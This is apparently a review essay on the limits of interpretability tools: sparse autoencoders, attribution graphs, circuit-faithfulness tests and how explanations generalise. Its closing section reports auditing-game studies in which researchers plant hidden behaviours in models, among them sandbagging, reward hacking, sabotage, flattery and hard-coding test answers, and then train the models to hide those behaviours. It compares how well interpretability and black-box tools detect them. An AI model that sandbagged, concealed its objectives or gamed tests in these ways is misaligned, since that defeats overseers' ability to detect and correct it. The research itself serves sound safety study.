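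The training data also limits which concepts an autoencoder can learn. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear only about 400 times in the 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used to train its GPT-4 autoencoder. OpenAI classed a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens, and trained dead latents to reduce the remaining error. A latent that correctly represented this rare concept would be classed as dead about 90% of the time, so training might well change it to represent something more common. Without such a method, many latents go unused. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet were ever active.

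In artificial data, researchers know the true features and can count how many an autoencoder finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests of four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 latents, on data with 3,200 known features. When every feature was equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none, and one of them found just three features. When some features were much more common than others, the best design recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data fairly well and still miss nearly all the rare features. The features in these tests had random, unrelated directions, so those of a real model may be easier or harder to find.

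*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for such failures. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the mixed activations, not the features that produced them. The two goals coincide when features are extremely sparse and so seldom overlap. Otherwise, the autoencoder can reproduce the activations without recovering the features. The paper proposes weighting the reconstruction error differently, which narrows the gap between the two goals.

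Chess can be used to test autoencoders on a trained model, because the moves determine what is on the board. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers tried to reconstruct the board from a chess-playing transformer's activations. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 out of 1, while simple classifiers trained to read each square scored 0.98. The activations contained the missing information, and a weighted sum could recover it, but the autoencoders had not isolated it. What they missed was clearly the same kind of information as what they found. However, the classifiers worked because the researchers already knew what to look for.

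Rare features thus fit the optimistic view in principle, because a large enough dictionary would include them. But finding a behaviour that occurs in one text in a million may take either an enormous dictionary or a good enough guess about the subject to train a specialised one.

### How attribution graphs work

Features describe what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from the prompt to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to show the steps in between (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

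To build an attribution graph, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one, so the transcoder needs to learn a persistent feature only once. In one case, this replaced a chain of seven nearly identical steps with a single feature.

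The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. For a small model with 18 layers and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on all text. Part of the difficulty is that an error in one layer changes the input to later layers, so errors accumulate.

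To explain the original model's answer to a particular prompt, the researchers then correct the replacement model. At every layer and token position, they add an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling in the normalisation steps at their values from the original model. The corrected model always gives the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes supply whatever the features fail to predict.

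When these quantities are fixed, one feature's influence on another is the first feature's activation times a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of these influences. For example, if two earlier features contribute 3 and 1 to a feature and an error node contributes 2, a third of the feature's total input of 6 is unexplained. Error nodes have no inputs, so a researcher tracing an answer backwards can't trace it past one.

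The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and people group similar ones by hand. The researchers then strengthen or suppress some features in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts. They report that it generally does, with some deviations.

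In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying its first letter, and from there to features for saying "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, an effect the graph doesn't cover.

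### How often the graphs give an answer

A companion study applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Shi and colleagues report that the researchers estimated the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers called this their own judgement and said it was difficult to quantify precisely. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version, said that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

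The quarter is one of several published figures for how much these tools explain:

| What researchers measured | Model | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations at one layer | Claude 3 Sonnet | At least 65% |
| Influence in the graph that doesn't pass through error nodes | 18-layer model | 61% |
| Prompts on which the replacement model chose the same token | 18-layer model | 50% |
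| Prompts for which the graph gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% |

Shi and colleagues warn against treating such figures as estimates of the same quantity. A graph could account for 90% of the influence and still be useless if the other 10% contained the decisive step.

An earlier study by Sam Marks and colleagues shows how much circuits made from autoencoder latents can depend on the error. About 100 latents in a small Pythia model explained most of its behaviour on a grammar task, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This is good evidence that latents are a better unit than neurons. But the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 is complete. Removing one group of error terms also severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable latents relied on error terms that people couldn't interpret.

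*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original attribution graphs were "useless" for many prompts because they left out how attention patterns form. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph shows a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which means only that some attention heads attended to "Sally" and copied it. It doesn't show why they attended to that word. Similarly, in multiple-choice questions, the graph showed the model copying the letter "B" but not why it chose B over A or C.

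### Tracing why a head attends to a word

An attention head gives each available position a score and attends most to the positions with the highest scores. If $q$ is the list of activations at the current position and $k$ is the list at another position, the score is

$$s = q^\top W k$$

where the head's weights determine $W$. Kamath and colleagues train autoencoders to write $q$ and $k$ as sums of features. Leaving aside constant terms, this gives

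$$s = \Big(\sum_i a_i u_i + e_q\Big)^{\!\top} W \Big(\sum_j b_j v_j + e_k\Big)$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the feature directions, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their strengths, and $e_q$ and $e_k$ are the reconstruction errors. Multiplying this out gives a separate contribution for each pair of features, $a_i b_j\, u_i^\top W v_j$. Researchers can sort the pairs by size and see which ones made the head attend. Both positions have a reconstruction error, so if features accounted for 80% of each side and everything contributed in proportion, pairs of features would account for only 64% of the score.

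Researchers also need to know which heads carried a particular signal. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through one head or none at each layer, so there are over 370,000 possible routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an autoencoder at every layer. Each connection in the graph then spans only one layer, and they can divide each connection among that layer's heads. But steps through MLP layers are no longer simple products, so an explanation may apply only to the prompt being studied.

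For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method shows that some heads first attend from "Sally" to the word before it and record at "Sally" that this word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the feature for aunt and uncle names in the relevant heads' attention scores, the model stopped saying "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, apparently because of self-repair. When they prevented the other heads from changing their attention, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

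Kamath and colleagues also studied how the model answers when someone asks whether a banana is yellow. One group of attention heads responds when the colour fits the object, as "yellow" fits "banana", and another responds when it doesn't, as with "red". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' inputs changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. An explanation based only on what the model copied between words would have missed this mechanism, since the two answers differ mainly in which heads attend.

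Other groups are working on the same problem. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify small sets of features that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from interpretable features and calculates how much of each score these features leave unexplained. Researchers can then notice when an explanation of a head's attention is missing something large.

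This work fills in a step that the original graphs left out, so part of their failure came from an omission in the method rather than from something incomprehensible in the model. It is less clear how much of the gap the work closes, because Kamath and colleagues describe only a handful of cases and give no new success rate to compare with the earlier rate of one quarter. Their method explains the score for one position at a time, but a head's attention depends on how the scores for all positions compare, and they still have to search by hand for features that steer a head away from the alternatives. They also leave aside the role of word order, which would matter if a text mentioned two different aunts.

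Reconstruction error also remains an obstacle. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the new graphs show that some heads attend to 1945 because it carries a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature to another option changes the model's choice. But Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the rest of the question.

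## Whether explanations tested on clear cases hold on harder ones

Error nodes in an attribution graph show where the explanation stops, but a circuit can fail without any such sign. Researchers usually choose a task that the model does well, collect clear examples of it, and look for a circuit that reproduces the model's answers on them. Finding one doesn't show that it accounts for unusual inputs, or that the same method would find the right circuit for a task nobody understands. Several groups have now retested explanations that passed their original tests, changing one thing such as the inputs, the task or the model.

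### Planted circuits and discovered ones

Nobody knows the correct circuit for a behaviour of an ordinary language model, so researchers can't check whether a method has found it. One solution is to build a network with a known circuit. A compiler called Tracr does this by turning a short program, which specifies the circuit, into the weights of a transformer.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), compared two planted circuits of this kind with four that researchers had discovered by hand. (This is a different group from the one that wrote about feature superposition.) Two of the discovered circuits are in GPT-2 Small. One is the name-copying circuit, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two are in much smaller transformers, where one does induction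 and the other fills in the documentation of Python functions. The group applied three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. With the tolerance they chose, each should win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence: if researchers remove the circuit, the score of what remains should have no relationship to the full model's score.
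- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To see how much an irrelevant connection matters, the group added random paths to the circuit and then deleted connections from those.

The planted circuits met these criteria. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the Python circuit passed only minimality, and the two circuits from GPT-2 Small passed none of the three. The circuits did worse in more realistic networks, but six circuits are too few to establish a trend.

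The equivalence test is also strict. It counts how often the circuit does better than the model and ignores the margin, so a circuit that was always very slightly worse would fail. In a less strict comparison, both GPT-2 Small circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they clearly contain something important. But they also contain many connections that matter little. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the connections in the year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

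Planted circuits are an easier test for the scoring methods too. Many automated methods search for circuits with a high faithfulness score, and researchers use the same score to choose among the results. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how reliable this choice is. They compared pairs of equally large circuits that the same method had found for the same task. For each pair, they measured which circuit matched the model's answers more often on new prompts, then counted how often the other circuit had the higher faithfulness score. Some pairs came from ten partly artificial networks with known circuits, and the rest from four tasks in pretrained language models.

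| What replaced the signals from outside the circuit | Wrong choices, networks with known circuits | Wrong choices, pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average activations | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the worst-case score is not much better than chance. But many of the wrong choices led to only a small loss. In a related experiment with edited versions of published circuits, the median loss in the pretrained models was one percentage point, or three answers out of 300, when the replacements came from other prompts. About one wrong choice in nine led to a loss of five points or more. The two sets of networks also differ in their tasks and in the circuits available to choose from, so realism may not be the only reason for the gap.

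Geng and colleagues traced many of the wrong choices to the replacements, which can make a component inside the circuit behave as it never does in the full model. They selected 100 wrong choices and restored some of the real signals, without changing either circuit. In 96 cases, the better circuit then scored better. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, which made success more likely, but they counted a restoration only if it also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, a very small restoration was enough, typically the missing connections into a single component, so these circuits were less self-contained than they looked.

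The published circuits also vary widely in how often they reproduce their networks' answers on new prompts. The name circuit in GPT-2 Small reproduced 99% of the answers, but the Python circuit reproduced only 34%. The ten known circuits all reproduced between 97% and 100%.

### The indirect-object circuit and the model's mistakes

The name circuit appears in most of these studies because it is the field's standard clear case. Wang and colleagues described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Its task, called indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with the name that occurs once, here "Mary". The task is well suited to study because a simple rule gives the answer, a program can generate any number of prompts, and GPT-2 Small rarely fails.

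The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which work roughly as follows:

1. Early heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Some do this directly, and others do it by induction.
2. Later heads, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated subject), carry this information to the end of the sentence. There it changes what the name movers look for, so that they attend less to "John".
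3. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
4. Negative name movers, such as L10H7, push the other way, and backup heads stand in for missing name movers.

Casper's example with Alice, Bob and Charlie's roller skates showed that this procedure doesn't cover every sentence in which someone gives something to someone. Some prompts of the standard form are harder cases too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, generated 100,000 standard prompts and found 884 on which GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the right one. If the circuit explains how the model ranks the names, the circuit should also rank the wrong name higher on those prompts.

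The circuit mostly fails to explain the model's answers on harder prompts. When the activations of all other heads were replaced with their averages, the circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The same circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 on the usual faithfulness measure, which doesn't show this gap because it averages over all prompts.

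Averages hide the problem because GPT-2 Small rarely makes mistakes on this task. The circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of prompts, but a rule that ignored the network and always gave the right name would agree on 99.1%. Agreement with the model therefore can't distinguish an explanation of the network from a list of correct answers here.

Three automated methods also found circuits that reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of the model's errors, although the methods had searched for circuits that match the model's predictions, right or wrong. This is partly because errors are rare. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight during one search, the circuits reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity can't be the whole reason, because the gap remained in a test with hard science questions, where a small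 Gemma model was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections kept 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

Models may make mistakes mainly when two answers are nearly tied and any disturbance can change the outcome. To check this, the group compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. On some science questions, the gap between errors and correct answers disappeared. A circuit in a Llama model reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of the errors. Such a circuit is unreliable whenever the decision is close, whether the model is right or wrong. On the indirect-object task, the gap remained in the same comparison.

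The group then looked for what the hand-built circuit was missing. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each one head at one kind of position in the sentence, and selected 63. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind never raised that share of errors above 41.3%, so the choice of heads mattered.

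Some of the added heads carry information about the object that changes hands. This information alters how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name, so the name movers copy the wrong name. To test this, the group replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as a bone, with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors only the larger circuit had reproduced. The group doesn't know which property of the object matters. Other added heads change how the network represents the correct name early on, which makes it harder for the name movers to find.

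These results give fairly good support to the view that the same methods will work on hard cases. The familiar heads kept their roles when the model made a mistake, and the original circuit had left out some of their inputs. But the explanation became much longer, with 63 additions to the original 26 heads. The additions improve its predictions on fewer than one prompt in 100 and leave a quarter of the errors unexplained.

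### Inputs unlike those used for discovery

Explanations often simplify a component as well as selecting it, and a simplification that works on familiar inputs may fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using a two-layer transformer that learned to match brackets. The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten pairs deep. The trained model was almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate when the nesting went deeper than in training.

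The model's first layer appears to compute how deeply nested each position is. Its second layer then seems to use that depth to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open, which determines the type of bracket that must close it.

The researchers simplified the second layer by compressing the lists of numbers that decide where the head attends, keeping only the few directions along which these lists vary most. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on the kinds of arrangement it had seen in training, but it did much worse than the original on new ones. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have concluded that the network had learned a shallower method than it had.

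The directions that vary most captured coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. That is often enough on short, familiar sequences, which have few open brackets to tell apart. The finer distinctions between depths account for little of the variation, but unfamiliar sequences require them. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness because they also first learn whatever contributes most to the average.

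Another simplification, which made the head attend only to the highest-scoring position, failed in the opposite direction. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Choosing better examples wouldn't have helped, because this simplification doesn't depend on any set of examples. The original model spreads some of its attention over the wrong brackets when the nesting is deep, and the simplification removed that flaw. An explanation of this kind would hide the failures that a safety researcher wants to predict.

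Friedman and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in larger models that learned to predict Java code. Compressed heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. The gap was largest where a model has to follow a precise rule, such as repeating a name that appeared earlier. Simplifying one head, which seems to do induction, cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. The gap was small for spaces and common keywords, which depend on many local clues, and there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java. These models were still small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time, so the figures don't show how large the effect would be for a whole circuit in a large model.

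Some explanations do pass tests like these. The bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse models, for example, correctly predicted a failure on very long lists.

A related weakness is that a method may find a different circuit if researchers replace a few of their examples with equivalent ones. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with this by running a discovery method many times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and keeping only the components that almost every run includes. Suppose each run drops any given example with probability $p$, and someone then changes $r$ of the examples. The share of runs that contain none of the changed examples is $p^r$, so the change can affect at most $1 - p^r$ of the runs. A component that appeared in a share $\tau$ of the original runs will keep its majority if

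$$\tau - (1 - p^r) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.95, this is guaranteed for any five changes, because the component keeps at least 54% of the votes, but not for six.

In an image classifier, this procedure kept neurons for teeth in the circuit for "African crocodile" and dropped one for birds, which was presumably there because some of the photographs contained birds. Across several sets of unusual images, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. On language tasks, including the indirect-object task, they needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy. These are the best results, not typical ones. The guarantee covers only small changes to the examples, so the better performance on unusual images was observed but is not guaranteed. A circuit could also be perfectly stable and still miss all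 of the model's mistakes.

### Other examples and other tasks

If each input used a different circuit, an explanation of a few inputs would be of little help in understanding the rest. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined whether examples of the same task share a circuit. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these selections.

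They also measured how specific the circuits were. If addition has its own circuit, ablating it should damage addition more than ablating another task's circuit does. They made all these measurements once with whole attention heads and MLP layers and once with single neurons, using two methods of estimating effects.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one example's components that belong to the task's circuit | 78–89% | 4–5% |
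| Extra accuracy lost when they ablated the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 1–5 points | 27–29 points |

The model uses whole heads and layers consistently within a task, but they are barely specific to it. Neurons are more specific, but the ones involved are rarely the same from one example to the next. A circuit should be a mechanism that the model uses throughout a task and mainly for that task, and neither heads and layers nor neurons meet both conditions. In a preliminary test on one model, sparse autoencoder latents behaved much like neurons, so switching to them didn't solve the problem.

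Some of the consistency is almost automatic, because MLP layers have large effects on nearly everything. With one of the methods, they made up as much as 98.5% of the circuits in the Gemma models. The smaller Gemma 2 model has 26 MLP layers, and a circuit with 10% of its components contains about 23 components. If all 23 were MLP layers, the circuits for any two examples would share at least 20 of them, even if the model used those layers in completely different ways. In a Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen of these were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

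There were exceptions. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks, so addition does seem to have components of its own. Ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task didn't affect accuracy at all, which isn't surprising if attention heads do most of the computation for that task.

Li and Subramani also compared the two methods of estimating effects. They measured overlap as the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So the choice of method could change the circuit more than the choice of task did.

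These results weaken an earlier argument that circuits transfer between tasks. Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They took this as a sign that the model uses the same procedure for both. They may be right, since the tasks are similar and name movers would be useful for each. But a high overlap between related tasks is evidence of a common procedure only if unrelated tasks overlap less, and Li and Subramani found large overlaps between addition and science questions, which have no obvious procedure in common.

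### Other models and larger ones

Whether an explanation carries over to another model depends on how specifically it names the parts. Sheng and Fu (2026) report in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that earlier studies of training and scale found that a model's procedure and its types of component can persist while the particular heads change. Trott's 1-back heads fit this pattern, since they formed at nearly the same time in every Pythia model but in different layers.

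Sheng and Fu's experiments show how easily a comparison of two models can mislead. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, some with ordinary weights and some with most weights fixed at zero. The ten highest-ranked attention heads in an ordinary model and a sparse one overlapped a great deal. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties can pick the same heads in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The connections between components overlapped little in any case, sometimes hardly more than they would by chance.

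In the same experiments, explaining how the models applied individual rules would not have fully explained how they combined them. Some proofs needed a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Others combined rules, such as proving "p and q, or r" when nothing is known about r. The circuits for combined proofs included components that were absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in a sparse model reduced accuracy on combined proofs but largely preserved it on single-rule proofs.

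The best-known test on a much larger model is DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, which Hendrycks and Hiscott cite. Lieberum and colleagues investigated how the model, once it has worked out the right answer to a multiple-choice question, produces the corresponding letter. Chinchilla has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, but tools developed on small models still worked, and the researchers identified a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that produce the letter.

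The group then tried to explain the heads that attend to the correct letter. On ordinary questions, they could compress the information that determines where these heads attend to a few dimensions without loss of performance. These dimensions seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as first or second, but this explained only part of what the heads did when the group replaced the usual letters with random ones. The same kind of compression later failed when Friedman and colleagues tested it on brackets, which suggests a possible reason. On ordinary questions, the second item is always labelled B, so the main directions of variation can't show whether the heads rely on the item's position or its letter.

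The heads may still be doing something understandable, despite the failure on random letters. They may use both the position and the letter, or some other property that the group didn't consider. The study is from 2023 and concerns one narrow skill, but it suggests that finding the right components in a large model is easier than explaining them.

### Random weights and rival circuits

Researchers studying clear cases rarely have to run two controls that matter a great deal on harder ones. The first is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. This may seem pointless on the indirect-object task, because GPT-2 Small clearly does the task and a random network can't. But when researchers study something less obvious, such as whether a model represents the mood of a text, they often have no independent evidence that the representation exists. Testing a random network then shows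 how much the method finds when there is no learned structure.

Besides its own test on an untrained BERT, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar findings for most of the field's tools. Sparse autoencoders, methods for finding circuits, and methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm have all produced plausible explanations of random networks. A 2025 study proved that current methods of the last kind can do this in general. *Dead Salmons* recommends treating the random network as a null hypothesis, so that a finding counts only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. For simple classifiers trained on activations, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

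The paper calls this "a very low bar". The comparison can show that a finding depends on training, but a wrong explanation may pass this test too. For example, if a head in GPT-2 Small copies names, the wrong description "copies capitalised words" would probably still fit the trained model better than a random copy.

The other control is to look for different explanations that pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They checked every possible circuit in it and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Even a single circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in more than one consistent way.

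Méloux and colleagues also started from a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed by several procedures with different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, and then the reverse. The researchers looked for sets of neurons that would respond to interventions exactly as the steps of one procedure or the other should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

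If they had stopped at the first match, they would have had a simple explanation with a perfect score and no hint that a rival existed. Nobody can list all the rival explanations in a larger network, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small alone allow about $2 \times 10^{43}$ different sets of heads. Researchers can still search for some rivals by penalising overlap with circuits they have already found. Sheng and Fu cite a 2026 study that did this in a language model and reported structurally different circuits that were all faithful on the same task.

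Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. If an explanation is only a tool for predicting and controlling a network, several can be equally good, and a researcher can use whichever is most convenient. That is reasonable as long as the explanations make the same predictions. They do on clear cases, where each reproduces the model's behaviour, but their predictions may differ on other inputs, as those of the pronoun circuits in the weight-sparse models did when both names had the same gender. Clear cases are therefore a poor basis for choosing between explanations, and a researcher who wants to rely on one needs to test it on inputs where the others predict something different.

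### Where, what and how

An explanation of a behaviour usually combines claims about where it happens, what the components do, and how they produce the result together. These claims don't carry over equally well:

| Claim | Other inputs for the same task | Other tasks and models |
|---|---|---|
| Where: these heads and layers matter | Usually holds, but the list is often incomplete | Tools for finding them work in larger models, but the particular heads can change |
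| What: this head copies names | Held on most of the mistakes that researchers traced, and only partly in Chinchilla | Types of component often recur |
| How: these steps produce the answer | Often fails on mistakes and unfamiliar inputs | Little direct evidence |

Claims about where something happens in a network hold on harder cases partly because they are so broad. For example, "the MLP layers matter" is true of nearly every input and task. Claims about a component's role are more informative, and it is encouraging that the indirect-object heads kept their roles even when the model chose the wrong name. But this evidence comes from one small model, and researchers could trace the mistakes only because they already understood the circuit and knew the right answer to every prompt.

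Claims about a network's whole procedure are the most useful for predicting what it will do in a new situation, but they have the worst record. The procedures that researchers publish usually solve the task correctly, while the network's own procedure also includes influences that sometimes cause errors. A circuit that explains a model's success is therefore a good place to start looking for the cause of a failure, but the cause may lie outside it.

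## Whether partial understanding finds the behaviour that matters

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks researchers can make models safer without explaining the messy parts of a network. One way to test this is to hide something in a model and see whether people can find it with current tools.

### What a fair test needs

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it. The investigators mustn't know the answer, because a suggestive feature is much easier to notice in hindsight. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The investigators didn't use sparse autoencoders, because training them for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later applied public autoencoders to two of the sandbagging models, knowing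 what to look for. They found signs that the investigators might have taken as evidence of sandbagging, but couldn't agree on how much the tool would have helped.

A fair test also compares interpretability with black-box methods, which don't look inside the model. If talking to a model reveals its secret, finding the same secret with an autoencoder doesn't show that understanding the network was necessary.

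Some of the models tested should be benign, so that researchers can count false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and two benign models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, since an auditor who wrongly flagged 30% of benign models would still clear both about half the time.

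### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game that later studies built on. Its researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the training process without doing what the developers want. They did this partly by training it on documents about reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal its objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

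Interpretability was only partly responsible for this success. Sam Marks, who led the work, later wrote that semantic search had proved a good baseline. Semantic search finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording, without examining the network's internals. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than he had thought. The training data in this game contained text about the behaviour, which probably made searching unusually effective. If a model picked up a goal indirectly, there might be no such text to find.

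In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents replaying the same game. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and it often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many investigations in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be inflated.

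### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing tools on a single model can't establish which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One version flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another passes impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code.

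They planted each behaviour using either 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which someone had observed it. To stop the models from confessing, they either trained them to imitate answers that revealed nothing, or did this and also penalised confessions. Using every combination of these methods for each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

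An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
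| The model writing the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model, and they helped only when a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts.

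Sheshadri and colleagues tested five interpretability tools. Two of them steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. The others were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which shows what word a middle layer would predict if it were the last) and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

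| How they planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Average change in success with interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up 6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

These averages understate how well the better tools work, because they include steering towards honesty. This steering often made models report faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. In the first row, the other four tools raised the success rate from 40% to about 51%. But the best black-box tool reached 86.6% on the same models.

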